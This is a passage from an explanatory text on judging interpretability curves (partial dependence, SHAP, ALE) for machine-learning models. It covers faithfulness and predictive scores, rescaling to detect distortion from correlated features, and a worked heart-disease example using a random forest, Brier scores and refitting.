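This first score also measures faithfulness to the model, but it covers only the part that separate curves can convey. In the earlier simulation with the outcome $X_1^2 + X_2 - 5X_1X_2$ plus noise, the interaction accounts for 96% of the variance of $f$, so the true PD curves of a perfect model would score only 0.04, even though each curve is exactly right.

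A second score compares the rebuilt predictions with the actual outcomes. For the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, this score is the probability that a randomly chosen yes case gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen no case. The original models averaged 0.917, the predictors rebuilt from SHAP 0.895, and those rebuilt from PD 0.890. An additive model fitted directly to the outcomes scored 0.900.

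The second score does use the data, but it tests the curves jointly as a predictor, so errors in two curves can cancel. In the earlier income example, the true slopes were 1 for schooling and 0 for school-leaving age, but one model had slopes of 3 and −2. Neither score would show that both of its PD curves are badly wrong, because together they would reproduce the model's own predictions perfectly and explain 46% of the variance in income, compared with 50% for the true function.

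Rescaling the PD curves can also warn that dependence between the features is distorting them. If the features are independent, multiplying each curve by its own best-fitting factor cannot improve the rebuilt predictions, except by chance. In the paper's simulations with a correlation of 0.85 between all features, this rescaling improved the score by 59% for a neural network and 38% for an SVM, but by only 7% for boosted trees and 4% for a random forest. A large gain therefore suggests distortion, but a small gain from a tree model does little to rule it out.

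### A worked case: heart disease and age

Molnar and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to know how heart disease relates to age and other characteristics in a public dataset of 918 patients. She fits a random forest and draws its marginal curve for age, which is the average prediction among patients of each age. The curve rises with age, most steeply around 55, and has a small bump around 50.

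**Model quality.** The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. It was 0.125 for the forest, 0.130 for a logistic regression and 0.258 for a decision tree. Giving every patient a probability of one half would score 0.25, so the tree did slightly worse than that, while the forest and the regression did much better. The forest's small lead over the regression is weak evidence for any details in its curve that a smooth curve would lack.

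The model's error limits the error of any marginal curve, so the typical error of the age curve is at most $\sqrt{0.125 - \text{noise}}$, where 0.125 is the model's Brier score. If the noise were 0.12, the limit would be 7 percentage points. If nothing is known about the noise, the limit is 35 points, which is too wide for the Brier score alone to establish that the curve is close to the truth.

**Refitting.** When the researcher averaged the curve over 15 refits, it still rose strongly around age 55, but the bump around 50 became smoother. The confidence band was also wider than a single forest's band, which ignores model variance. She can keep the rise as a finding but should drop the bump. The wider band still doesn't account for the forest's bias, or for errors in a second forest that she used to generate realistic values of the other features for each age.

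The researcher can check this kind of curve for bias directly, because its target is the share of patients of each age who have the disease. The researcher can calculate that share in each age group and compare it with the curve. In a group of 100 patients, the standard error of the share is at most 5 percentage points. PD and ALE curves can't be checked this way, because computing their targets requires knowing $f$ with the other features held fixed.

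To test whether the forest tends to exaggerate the steepness around 55, she can repeatedly simulate outcomes for the same patients, with risk rising evenly with age, and refit the forest each time. If the refitted forests often show a similar jump, the original jump is not evidence that the patients' risk rises sharply around 55.

Refitting also gave an interval for the importance of age, meaning how much age adds to the prediction when the other features are known. The interval included zero, as did the intervals for all the other features except the type of chest pain and one electrocardiogram measurement. Age may therefore add something to the other features, but the data don't show that it does.

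If the counts by age agree with the curve, she can conclude at most that heart disease was more common among older patients in the population these 918 came from. If the simulation does not reproduce the jump, she can add that the increase was probably steepest around 55. Neither conclusion implies that ageing causes the disease, that age matters among patients who are otherwise alike, or that the same percentages hold for people who never had these tests.
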